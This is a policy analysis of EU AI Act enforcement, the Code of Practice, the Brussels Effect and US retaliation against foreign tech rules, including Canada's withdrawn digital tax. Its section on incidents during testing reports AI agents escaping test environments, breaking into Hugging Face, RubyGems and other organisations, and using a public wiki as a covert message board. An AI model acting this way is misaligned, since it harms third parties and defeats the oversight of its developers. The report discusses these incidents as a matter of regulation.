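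The mapping supports Leicht's claim that these laws have little effect on development. Outside the EU and Korea, almost no binding rule applies to a developer before it releases a model, and Korea's fine could not force a costly change. His claim that the laws do harm is harder to assess, because he describes a plausible political reaction but gives no example of an American safety measure that failed because of a middle power's law.

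Leicht's argument also applies better to some laws than to others. The International Trade Administration only advises American companies to check whether they need a Korean representative. This is weak evidence that the United States accepts the requirement, but it suggests that an inexpensive duty can still be treated as routine compliance. Leicht acknowledged in an earlier essay, *The Awareness Gap*, that regulation could give middle powers some leverage. If many countries slowed the spread of AI, developers would earn less abroad and might attract less investment, but one country acting alone would have little effect.

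### Replies and the gaps a state can close alone

Schwab and colleagues reply that most middle powers have already made the change Leicht recommends. The great majority of these states' rules concern how people deploy AI, for instance in banks, public offices and online platforms. The researchers consider this a different kind of regulation with its own purposes and warn against treating it as a failed attempt to govern frontier models. If they are right, Leicht's criticism applies mainly to the EU, a few unpassed bills and the campaigns of safety advocates.

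Commentators also disagree about whether rules for developers have to spread abroad to be worthwhile. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph's argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare fuller documents only for the markets that require them. This makes compliance cheap but means a strict state's rules do little for anyone else. They contrast this with Iradukunda's argument that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, so a company that signs the code will follow them worldwide. Korea's duties look closer to Christoph's description, since they consist largely of assessments and reports, but they could still change a model if an assessment uncovered a risk that the developer then had to reduce.

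The most practical reply is for a state to close the gaps that don't require an international agreement. It could give its evaluation body the power to act on a failed test, or require the body to pass its findings to a regulator that has that power. It could appoint someone to look for breaches of an existing ban. It could also specify what triggers an incident report, who receives it, when it is due and what happens to a company that doesn't send one. Dubai's financial zone did something similar when it added a certification scheme to restrictions it had adopted three years earlier.

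A state with little power over developers can also work through a regulator that has more. Schwab and colleagues suggest that it could keep a database of serious incidents and share it with the EU's AI Office, which can demand information from developers and restrict a model's sale in Europe. The state would then depend on the AI Office to decide which incidents deserve attention.

These reforms would help states enforce their rules more than influence AI development, and some could discourage cooperation. Companies give Britain's institute access voluntarily, and they might offer less if it could punish them for what it found. A state could make access compulsory, but it would then need a credible sanction for refusal.

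South Korea could go further on its own than most states. It has an AI Safety Institute and a ministry that can issue corrective orders, and it requires foreign developers to appoint representatives. Parliament could require the ministry to act on the institute's tests and could tie the fine to turnover. That would give developers a reason to take the orders seriously, but also to ask the US government for help.

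## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

The EU can already fine an AI developer in proportion to its turnover and act on a model's test results, two powers that South Korea lacks. Both powers come from the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

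The rules for models are separate from those for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products like machinery. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that this delay does not affect the model rules. Leicht's complaint about the Act's repeated delays is therefore much stronger for the high-risk rules than for the model rules that bind OpenAI.

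Developers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under the rules since 2 August 2025, but nobody could punish them for a breach during the first year. Models already on the market when those duties began generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Which developers the Act covers

Article 2 of the AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou is covered once it offers its model in the EU, even for free.

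The heavier duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk that a very capable model causes large-scale harm. Article 51 presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

DeepSeek's R1 is a well-known model that stays below the threshold. DeepSeek trained its base model, which uses 37 billion parameters at each step, on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, so the presumption would not apply.

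A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends. It can then contest the presumption by arguing that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because a great many European businesses use it.

### The duties in Articles 53 to 55

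Article 53 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, explain the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk.

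Article 54 requires a developer outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it, with the same exception for open-source models. The representative keeps the documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Korea's Act itself places no comparable duty on representatives.

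Article 55 sets extra duties for developers of models with systemic risk. The developer must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and must assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and tampering. The Commission's list of relevant risks includes chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

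These articles are short and leave a lot open. Article 55 doesn't specify which tests are good enough or how much risk is acceptable.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail of the Act's rules. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't sign has to show this some other way.

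The safety chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a framework that defines levels of risk in advance and specifies which ones the signatory will accept. Before releasing a model, it sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, normally with results from outside evaluators. The chapter also specifies what counts as "undue delay" in reporting incidents. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

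About two dozen companies had signed the whole Code by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. xAI must still comply with the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the original list of signatories.

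Kaplan's objection has some merit, because the Act never mentions a five-day deadline, for example. But refusing to sign the Code did not exempt Meta from the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and the Commission had warned that companies outside the Code could expect more questions. Signing can also help a company that faces a fine, because the Commission must consider commitments under the Code when it sets the amount.

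### From information requests to fines

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the AI Office's powers to request information, evaluate models and order changes as steps of increasing severity. Fines can follow at any stage.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Main safeguard for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | The request must give its purpose and legal basis |
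| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | The Commission must specify the access it needs |
| Measures (Article 93) | Order the developer to comply or reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU | The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer can reply to preliminary findings and go to the EU's Court of Justice |

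A separate regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), sets out the details of evaluations and fines. It lets the Commission ask for the model's weights (its trained parameters), its source code and the same access as the developer's employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators are doing. Korea's ministry has no comparable powers.

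The regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it has proved a breach, based on a first look at the evidence, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. A developer could challenge this power in court, because the Act authorised the Commission to write procedures for evaluations and fines, and a ban is arguably more than a procedure. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August 2026 as the date the regulation takes effect, so the Commission could not use this power in its first week of enforcement.

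The European Commission's *Article 101* bases the maximum fine on turnover in the preceding financial year. OpenAI reportedly took in about 13 billion dollars in 2025, so in 2026 its ceiling would be

0.03 × 13 billion = 390 million dollars.

That is almost 20,000 times Korea's maximum. The cap on a fine in 2027 would depend on OpenAI's 2026 revenue, rising by $300 million for each additional $10 billion. The alternative cap of €15 million applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

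The Commission is also better placed to collect fines than the regulators that pursued Clearview or OpenAI. Under the EU treaties, its fines are enforceable in every member state. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models under the Act, so a developer can't move its case to another authority by opening an office in Dublin, as OpenAI in effect did with its Italian case.

In the bargaining model, F is large and p is high for any developer that has subsidiaries in Europe or is owed money by European customers. The EU's position is weaker on q, the chance that the Commission restricts a model that millions of Europeans use, because a restriction would hurt those users and the United States might retaliate with tariffs.

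### The first information requests

The Commission first used its powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent requests for information. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office. Forkast gives the date as 29 August, and *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives it as 1 September. Both must be wrong, because two news outlets had already covered the requests on 26 August. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes a press briefing at which the Commission confirmed the requests, and the September date probably comes from that briefing.

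The European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission did not name the companies. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, gave the fullest account of the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

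Some of the Commission's requests went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned safety. The Commission asked how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The copyright requests went to over 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every developer, because it was already in close contact with some of them.

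Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law and under the Digital Services Act, which the Commission is using against X, a company may decline to answer a simple request without being fined, but it may not give false information. To compel an answer, the Commission must adopt a formal decision.

The AI Act makes no such distinction. The European Commission's *Article 91* does not use the word "simple", and it requires the developer to supply what the Commission asks for. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply and for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) likewise reports that the Commission can fine a company for refusal alone, wherever it has its headquarters.

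When the Commission requests information from a company, Article 91 obliges it to warn of fines for bad answers, but doesn't mention a warning about giving no answer. This may be why the Commission would, according to Euractiv, send a second request before fining a company for silence. So although a first request is legally binding, a company can probably ignore it for a while with little risk of a fine.

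By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a summary of the Euronews report in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). It's unclear whether these requests were part of the August batch. In September the Commission still would not say whether either company had received one.

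By early December, the Commission did not appear to have ordered a formal evaluation, restricted a model or fined a developer under these rules. But its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had publicly mentioned recalls on 11 September, when he said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to mention its strongest power in connection with particular incidents. A recall is still unlikely, and it would work only for a model that the developer runs on its own servers.

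### Incidents during testing

The incident that drew the most attention happened in July 2026, before the enforcement powers began. OpenAI announced that models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). But OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office (Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). If it did so before the blog post appeared, Benifei was wrong about the order of events.

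He still had a point that the AI Office depends on others for information. It could not have known about a private test in California unless OpenAI, its victim or an employee told it. The Office now has a secure channel for whistleblowers, which may help a little. Developers also have a formal duty to report to the Office, but that duty has gaps.

The Act defines a serious incident by its result, such as a death, serious harm to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Many break-ins cause none of these. Herbosch considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. In September, after researchers revealed an attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had not formally reported it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law does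 not make clear how serious an incident has to be to require a report.

OpenAI did file a report on another episode that month, in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Regnier would not say when the report arrived. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before the company confirmed it. The Code's deadlines are of little use to the public if the Commission keeps the dates of reports secret.

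A more basic dispute is whether the Act covers testing at all. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption puts tests outside the Act. On this view, a developer could lose control of an unreleased model during a test without breaching the Act, though it might break other laws.

The Commission has two good replies in the text. First, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers has arguably entered those conditions, even if nobody intended it to. Second, Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks from the "development" of a model as well as its sale and use, which would make little sense if everything before the sale were exempt.

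These replies are much weaker for a model that a developer keeps for its own use than for one that is on sale in Europe or soon will be. If the exemption covers models kept for internal use, the EU can influence how developers prepare a product for release but has no say over experiments with their most capable systems, which may pose the greatest dangers.

### The people who would do the testing

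The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). This is consistent with an earlier report by Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, which said that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. These staff have to read companies' answers, follow up on incidents and prepare any tests, while each large developer can assign its own engineers and lawyers to a single case.

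Forkast reported that the Office was recruiting about 40 more contract staff, including technology specialists and lawyers, with applications due by 8 September. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on testing. The European Commission (2026) plans a separate EU capacity to evaluate models, including for cybersecurity, but does not expect it to start work until 2027.

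Until then the Commission can draw on outside experts. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert the Office to systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. The Commission can also appoint panel members or other experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

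The Commission may struggle to find enough experts. Before appointing one, it has to consider any contracts the person has had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but many of the people with experience testing frontier models have done it for the companies that make them.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. At least in Anthropic's case, that access began with an offer from the company. The EU gained access to two of the most advanced models sooner through cooperation than through compulsion. A company can withdraw its offer, but it is probably less likely to do so because the EU can demand access under Article 92.

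Thirty-six people can send questions and notice evasive answers, but they are probably too few to evaluate several developers' main models at once, particularly since a new version may replace each model within months.

### Bradford's conditions for the Brussels Effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the Brussels Effect in 2012 and set out five conditions for it in her 2020 book of the same name.

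For companies to follow its rules worldwide, a jurisdiction needs a large market, so that they would rather comply than leave. It needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise and powers to enforce its rules. It has to choose strict rules, since companies that follow the strictest standard usually satisfy the others as well. The rules must apply to "inelastic targets", such as consumers, who will not move abroad to escape them as investors might. Finally, companies' conduct must be indivisible, meaning that it is legally, technically or economically impractical to follow one standard in Europe and another elsewhere.

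The EU meets most of these conditions for AI models. It has about 450 million residents, and OpenAI cannot escape the Act by moving its headquarters. Its rules are stricter than those of Korea or California, at least in requiring tests and giving the regulator access to models. The regulator has strong legal powers but is short of staff. There is real doubt about whether the EU meets the condition of indivisibility, which requires that companies find it impractical to offer different versions in different markets.

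Christoph, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, compares the AI Act with the GDPR to argue that only the paperwork needs to differ between markets. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt their systems for storing data and recording consent. Running a second, weaker system for other countries would then have cost more than using the new one everywhere. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the expensive part is the model, which the developer can leave unchanged.

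Christoph and Iradukunda disagree less than they seem to. Iradukunda considers the Code's model-level safety measures too expensive to adapt to each market. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where safety rules may eventually require changes to the model, provided the EU specifies them early enough to affect its design. Both also treat the rules as all alike, although some duties are much easier to confine to Europe than others.

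| Duty | Can the developer confine it to Europe? | Likely effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and incident reports for the AI Office | Yes, easily | Little |
| Public summary of training content | No, once it is online | Anyone can read it |
| Leaving out works whose owners have opted out | Only by training a second model | Every user gets a model trained without them |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | No, if all markets share a model | The developer knows of the danger everywhere, but need not act on it |
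| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Yes, with a separate final version | Probably the same refusals |
| Filters on requests and answers | Yes, country by country | Depends on the developer |
| Protecting the model from theft | Hardly, since a stolen copy works anywhere | The same protection |

Iradukunda is clearly right about security. A developer that stores identical parameters in several countries gains nothing from guarding them well in Frankfurt if it guards them badly in Virginia, because a thief needs only one copy. The argument is weaker for safeguards against misuse. Some of these are filters that run alongside a model, and xAI showed in January that it could restrict Grok's output in only certain countries. Even when a developer trains a model to refuse requests, it does so late in training, and repeating that stage costs far less than repeating the whole process.

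Even if separate versions for different markets are cheap to make, most developers will probably use the same safeguards everywhere unless a European requirement annoys their customers. A company that knowingly sold Americans a version with weaker protection against biological weapons would have to explain that decision after an accident.

Europe's influence is harder to show. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published safety frameworks before the Code existed, and California now requires large developers to have one. The best sign of European influence is a small change to Google DeepMind's framework, which applies to its models worldwide. The Code requires every signatory to its safety chapter to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind added that risk to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code was published. Google did not attribute the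 change to the Code, and its researchers had studied manipulation for years, so the timing only suggests a link.

### Products that came late to Europe

If European rules are costly enough, a developer can keep a product out of Europe instead of changing it for everyone. American companies have done this several times, usually for a few months.

| Product | Launch elsewhere | Europe | Main legal issue |
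|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Spring 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection; Ireland's regulator wanted more information |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | Meta had blamed unpredictable regulation |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | Competition rules for large platforms |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | OpenAI named no particular law |

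These launches are poor evidence about the effect of Articles 53 to 55, because they all came before the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the companies that gave a specific reason mostly pointed to other laws. No large developer appears to have publicly blamed those articles for withholding a frontier model. This is hard to confirm, because companies don't always explain why a feature is missing, and in September the Commission declined to say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU.

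Meta's licence was the most far-reaching case, but its exclusion mainly affected European developers. They could not build products with the vision models, though Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with them.

The rules for general-purpose models could cause similar delays in future. The Code requires signatories to report on a model's risks before releasing it in Europe, so a company racing a competitor may prefer to launch in the United States first and finish the report afterwards. Europeans would then wait a few weeks for a model no safer than the one Americans already had, unless work on the report uncovered a problem the developer had missed.

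## Canada's withdrawn digital tax and American retaliation against foreign rules

In June 2025 Canada withdrew a tax on large technology companies, two days after the United States broke off trade talks over it. This is the clearest recent case of a country making another give up a law that its own companies disliked, although the law was not an AI rule. Canada depends so heavily on exports to the United States that the losses it expected from American retaliation were enough to make it withdraw the tax.

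### Who would have paid the tax

The tax was 3 per cent of a company's revenue from Canadian users of online marketplaces, targeted advertising and social media, and from selling data about those users. It applied only to companies with worldwide revenue of at least 750 million euros, and the first 20 million Canadian dollars a year were exempt. A company with a billion dollars of such revenue in Canada would therefore have owed

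0.03 × (1,000 − 20) = 29.4 million Canadian dollars a year.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Uber and Airbnb were among the companies expected to pay the tax. A ChatGPT subscription doesn't fit any of the taxed categories, so a developer that earns most of its revenue from subscriptions would have owed little.

Canada's digital services tax was meant to tax revenue from Canadians that might otherwise escape tax, until countries agreed on a common system, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025). Parliament's budget office expected it to raise 7.2 billion Canadian dollars over five years. The law took effect in 2024 but applied retroactively from 2022, according to Zawya's *Canada rescinds digital services tax in bid to advance trade talks*. American companies' first payment, due on 30 June 2025, therefore covered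 three years and came to about two billion US dollars. Google had already begun adding a 2.5 per cent fee to Canadian advertisers' bills to cover the cost.

American opposition to the tax predates Donald Trump's second term. The Biden administration asked for formal consultations under the North American trade agreement in August 2024, and Canada kept the tax anyway.

### The withdrawal

In mid-June 2025 Trump and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, met at the G7 summit in Alberta and set 21 July as the target date for a trade deal. On 27 June Trump cut off the talks, calling Canada's digital tax a "blatant attack" and promising to set a new tariff on Canadian goods within a week. On 29 June Canada announced that it would rescind the tax and halt the collection due the next day, and the two leaders agreed to resume negotiations.

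Canada sells more than 500 billion Canadian dollars' worth of goods to the United States each year. An extra tariff of 0.3 per cent on all of them would have raised about as much as the tax did, though American importers would have paid part of it. Trump was threatening a much higher tariff, so Canada had good reason to withdraw the tax if it thought this would prevent the tariff.

Canada and the United States missed the July deadline, and on 1 August the US raised its tariff on Canadian goods not covered by the trade agreement from 25 to 35 per cent. In October 2025 Trump broke off the talks again over a television advertisement in which the province of Ontario quoted Ronald Reagan criticising tariffs. The US Supreme Court later struck down the 35 per cent tariff along with Trump's other emergency tariffs.

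In another concession, Carney rolled back parts of Canada's Online Streaming Act, which made foreign streaming services pay towards Canadian programmes. In July 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said he was glad about both changes but that Canadians "don't really get credit for doing something bad and then undoing it" (The Canadian Press, *Canada's concessions have meant little to Trump administration*, 2026).

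A deal seemed close the next month, when Canada's trade minister arrived in Washington to meet Greer, as AFP reported in *US, Canada resume talks to finalize trade deal as details emerge* (2026). The talks collapsed within days. Trump then imposed 50 per cent tariffs on about 20 billion dollars' worth of Canadian exports, under a 1930 law aimed at countries that discriminate against American trade. Canada had already given way on technology, but the United States found other grounds for tariffs. Percival's *Canada Expects Trump to Lift Sweeping Tariffs Under Trade Deal* lists the main American complaints as cars, dairy and alcohol.

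*Culture change* (Collins, 2026) reported calls to bring back the tax and the streaming payments, including from the leader of the Bloc Québécois. Carney refused in September, according to *Carney Won’t Bring Back Canada’s Tech Tax or Streaming Fees* (Blake, 2026). On 1 December, Carney was still negotiating and said he expected any deal to remove the 50 per cent tariffs.

Canada's only demonstrable gain from withdrawing the tax was the resumption of talks. Most Canadian exports continued to enter the United States duty-free under the trade agreement, an exemption worth much more than the tax. Withdrawing the tax may have helped preserve that exemption, but nobody has shown that it did. Greer's remark weakens the American position in later disputes, because a government that expects no credit for a concession has less reason to make one.

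### What a home state can do for its companies

The first Trump administration investigated several countries' digital taxes but made a deal with them before any tariffs took effect, according to Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025). In February 2025 Trump ordered a new review, which also covered the EU's Digital Services Act and its Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms. His administration has since used or threatened many different measures.

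| Tool | Example | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Trump threatened 100 per cent on goods from European countries with digital taxes, June 2026 | Apparently not imposed |
| Section 301 investigation | Trump announced one into EU fines on American technology companies, July 2026 | Unclear whether officials formally opened it |
| Visa restrictions | The State Department barred a former EU commissioner and four campaigners, December 2025 | A judge temporarily blocked the arrest or deportation of one who lives in the United States |
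| Conditions in trade agreements | South Korea promised not to discriminate against American companies in digital policy, November 2025 | A political commitment, apparently not a ratified treaty |
| Refusal to enforce foreign orders | A Florida court considered Brazilian orders against the video platform Rumble, February 2025 | The judge found that Rumble did not have to obey orders that Brazil had not properly served |

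Tariffs are the quickest way for the United States to retaliate. In June 2026 Trump threatened EU countries with 100 per cent tariffs over digital services taxes. The tariffs would have overridden existing trade deals, according to *欧盟回应特朗普关税威胁* (惠, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* describes the threat more narrowly, as aimed at countries planning new taxes. The difference matters to France, which has taxed digital revenue at 3 per cent since 2019 and so might fall outside the narrower threat. Trump had threatened tariffs on French wine earlier that month, and President Emmanuel Macron refused to drop the tax.

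Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate foreign practices that burden American business and respond with tariffs or other restrictions. This process is slower than imposing emergency tariffs, but probably harder to challenge in court now that the emergency tariffs have been struck down. Bhatti's *USTR launches Brazil 301 investigation* reports that Greer's office opened an investigation of Brazil in July 2025 that included digital trade. Companies and investors can also petition for an investigation. USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* includes a petition about South Korea's treatment of Coupang, an online retailer listed in New York.

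The exporters hurt by Section 301 tariffs often have nothing to do with technology. Yan Guangpu, a trade specialist quoted in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026), sees this as the law's most damaging feature. A French winemaker threatened with a tariff over taxes on Google, for example, has a reason to lobby against those taxes.

The United States can also retaliate against foreign technology companies directly. In December 2025 Greer's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, and Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists France's Mistral, the best-known European developer of AI models, among the companies the office named. This complicates the argument that a domestic model gives a state more freedom to enforce its rules, because Washington can also retaliate against a domestic developer that sells to Americans.

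The visa bans affect individuals more than they affect laws. The State Department accused the campaigners and Thierry Breton, who had overseen the Digital Services Act as a commissioner, of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One of the campaigners, Imran Ahmed, runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which estimated how many sexualised images Grok had produced. A ban does very little harm to the EU as an institution, but it could make an official with family or a future career in the United States more cautious, much as the threat of arrest in Europe might affect Clearview's managers.

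Promises in trade agreements last longer than threats and can shape laws before a parliament passes them. South Korea's promise, which ITIF (2026) calls an important but insufficient step, should not prevent the country from enforcing the AI Basic Act. The Act's safety duties depend on computing power and apply to Korean developers too. Only foreign companies have to appoint a representative, because Korean companies already have an address where the ministry can reach them.

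Laws that block foreign judgments would add the least, because American courts already refuse to collect foreign fines like those against Clearview, and no American statute can protect money that a company keeps in Europe. A 2010 federal law also stops American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of American protections for speech. In 2026, Wyoming legislators proposed a bolder law that would let people sue foreign governments for trying to censor them.

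### Fines the EU imposed anyway

The EU kept fining American technology companies through all of this.

| Date | Company | Law | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Apple | Digital Markets Act | €500m |
| April 2025 | Meta | Digital Markets Act | €200m |
| September 2025 | Google | General competition law | €2,950m |
| December 2025 | X | Digital Services Act | €120m |
| July 2026 | Google | Digital Markets Act | €890m |

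The fines total 4.66 billion euros. The Commission imposed the latest one on Google for favouring its own services in search results and for stopping app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside its store. Two days earlier, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of Congress wanted an investigation of the Digital Markets Act. Trump announced an investigation the day after the fine. *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026) quotes his prediction that the penalties "will be entirely reversed".

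The fines were small for the companies concerned. Google's July fine of about a billion dollars was 0.25 per cent of the 403 billion dollars in revenue that its parent, Alphabet, had the previous year. The maximum under the Digital Markets Act is 10 per cent. Fear of retaliation may have kept the fines low, but their size is weak evidence of this because the law is new and the Commission has to consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted. The order to change the product, which Google had 60 days to obey, probably matters more to the company than the fine.

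There is better evidence that American pressure delayed one decision. The Commission was about to announce its September 2025 fine on Google when its trade commissioner objected, out of concern for a tariff deal with Washington. The Commission imposed the full fine a few days later.

American pressure has since moved from single fines to enforcement in general. In April 2026 Greer said his government was discussing the Digital Markets Act with the Commission "really for the first time ever", according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). In October POLITICO reported, in a passage posted by Penfrat (2026), that the United States would not lower its tariffs on European steel unless Brussels softened its enforcement of that law. The Commission declined to comment. If its digital investigations slow, this pressure will be a plausible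 reason.

### Rules the EU delayed or dropped

It is tempting to blame Washington for every European retreat since 2025, but Europeans wanted most of them too.

| Change | American pressure | European reasons |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI rules postponed by 16 months for most uses | The Trump administration criticised the AI Act | More than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a pause; several governments agreed; technical standards were late |
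| Proposed law on liability for AI withdrawn, February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI rules in Paris the same day | The Commission saw no prospect of agreement among lawmakers |
| Fees on heavy users of telecoms networks ruled out, August 2025 | The EU promised this in a joint statement with the United States | Many governments already opposed the fees |
| Environmental and human rights rules for supply chains cut back | The United States wanted deeper cuts | European businesses had asked for cuts |

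The AI liability proposal had been stuck for more than two years, and the Commission had prepared its list of proposals to withdraw before Vance's speech, so it is misleading that the speech and the withdrawal fell on the same day. The network fees are the best example of American influence, but the idea was unpopular and the United States only turned it into a promise not to pursue it. On supply chains, the summary in Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026) attributes the cuts to pressure from businesses and reports the American complaint that they did not go far enough.

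The EU's changes to the AI Act suggest that American pressure was not the main cause of its delays. The EU postponed the high-risk rules, which drew the most complaints from European companies. The rules for general-purpose AI models affect American developers most, yet the Commission's powers to enforce them began on schedule in August 2026. However, the Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules, so the United States has had less to retaliate against.

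### Do the rules discriminate against American companies?

The United States complains that these laws don't mention nationality but have thresholds chosen to catch American companies. The Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", platforms with very large revenues or market values and many users. Superville and Binkley list six, of which five are American and the sixth is ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Digital taxes also have size thresholds. Crowell & Moring's *USTR Launches 301 Investigations into Digital Services Taxes* reports that most of the taxes under American investigation in 2020 applied only to companies with worldwide revenue above 750 million euros, the same threshold that Canada later used. Greer argues that the EU's fines on Google alone exceed 2 per cent of the EU's budget, more than many member states contribute.

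ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives money from large technology companies, wants Section 301 tariffs if talks on the Digital Markets Act fail. Its argument deserves consideration despite that funding, because a legislator who knows which companies are above a threshold can use it to single out foreign ones without naming a country.

Europeans reply that their rules apply to companies because of their size and conduct. Most of the largest platforms are American, so any law about large platforms will mostly affect American companies. Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, defended the July fine by saying that gatekeepers have to give other businesses a fair chance. Many of the complainants who benefit are American app developers.

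A fair test of a size threshold is whether it has a reason unrelated to nationality. Digital taxes are the easiest to criticise on this test, because the supposed gap in taxing digital business also exists for companies with revenue of 500 million euros, although collecting from many small firms would cost more. Canada's decision to backdate its tax to 2022 made the tax look even more like it was aimed at a few particular companies. The Digital Markets Act is easier to defend, because a platform's power over other businesses does grow with its size.

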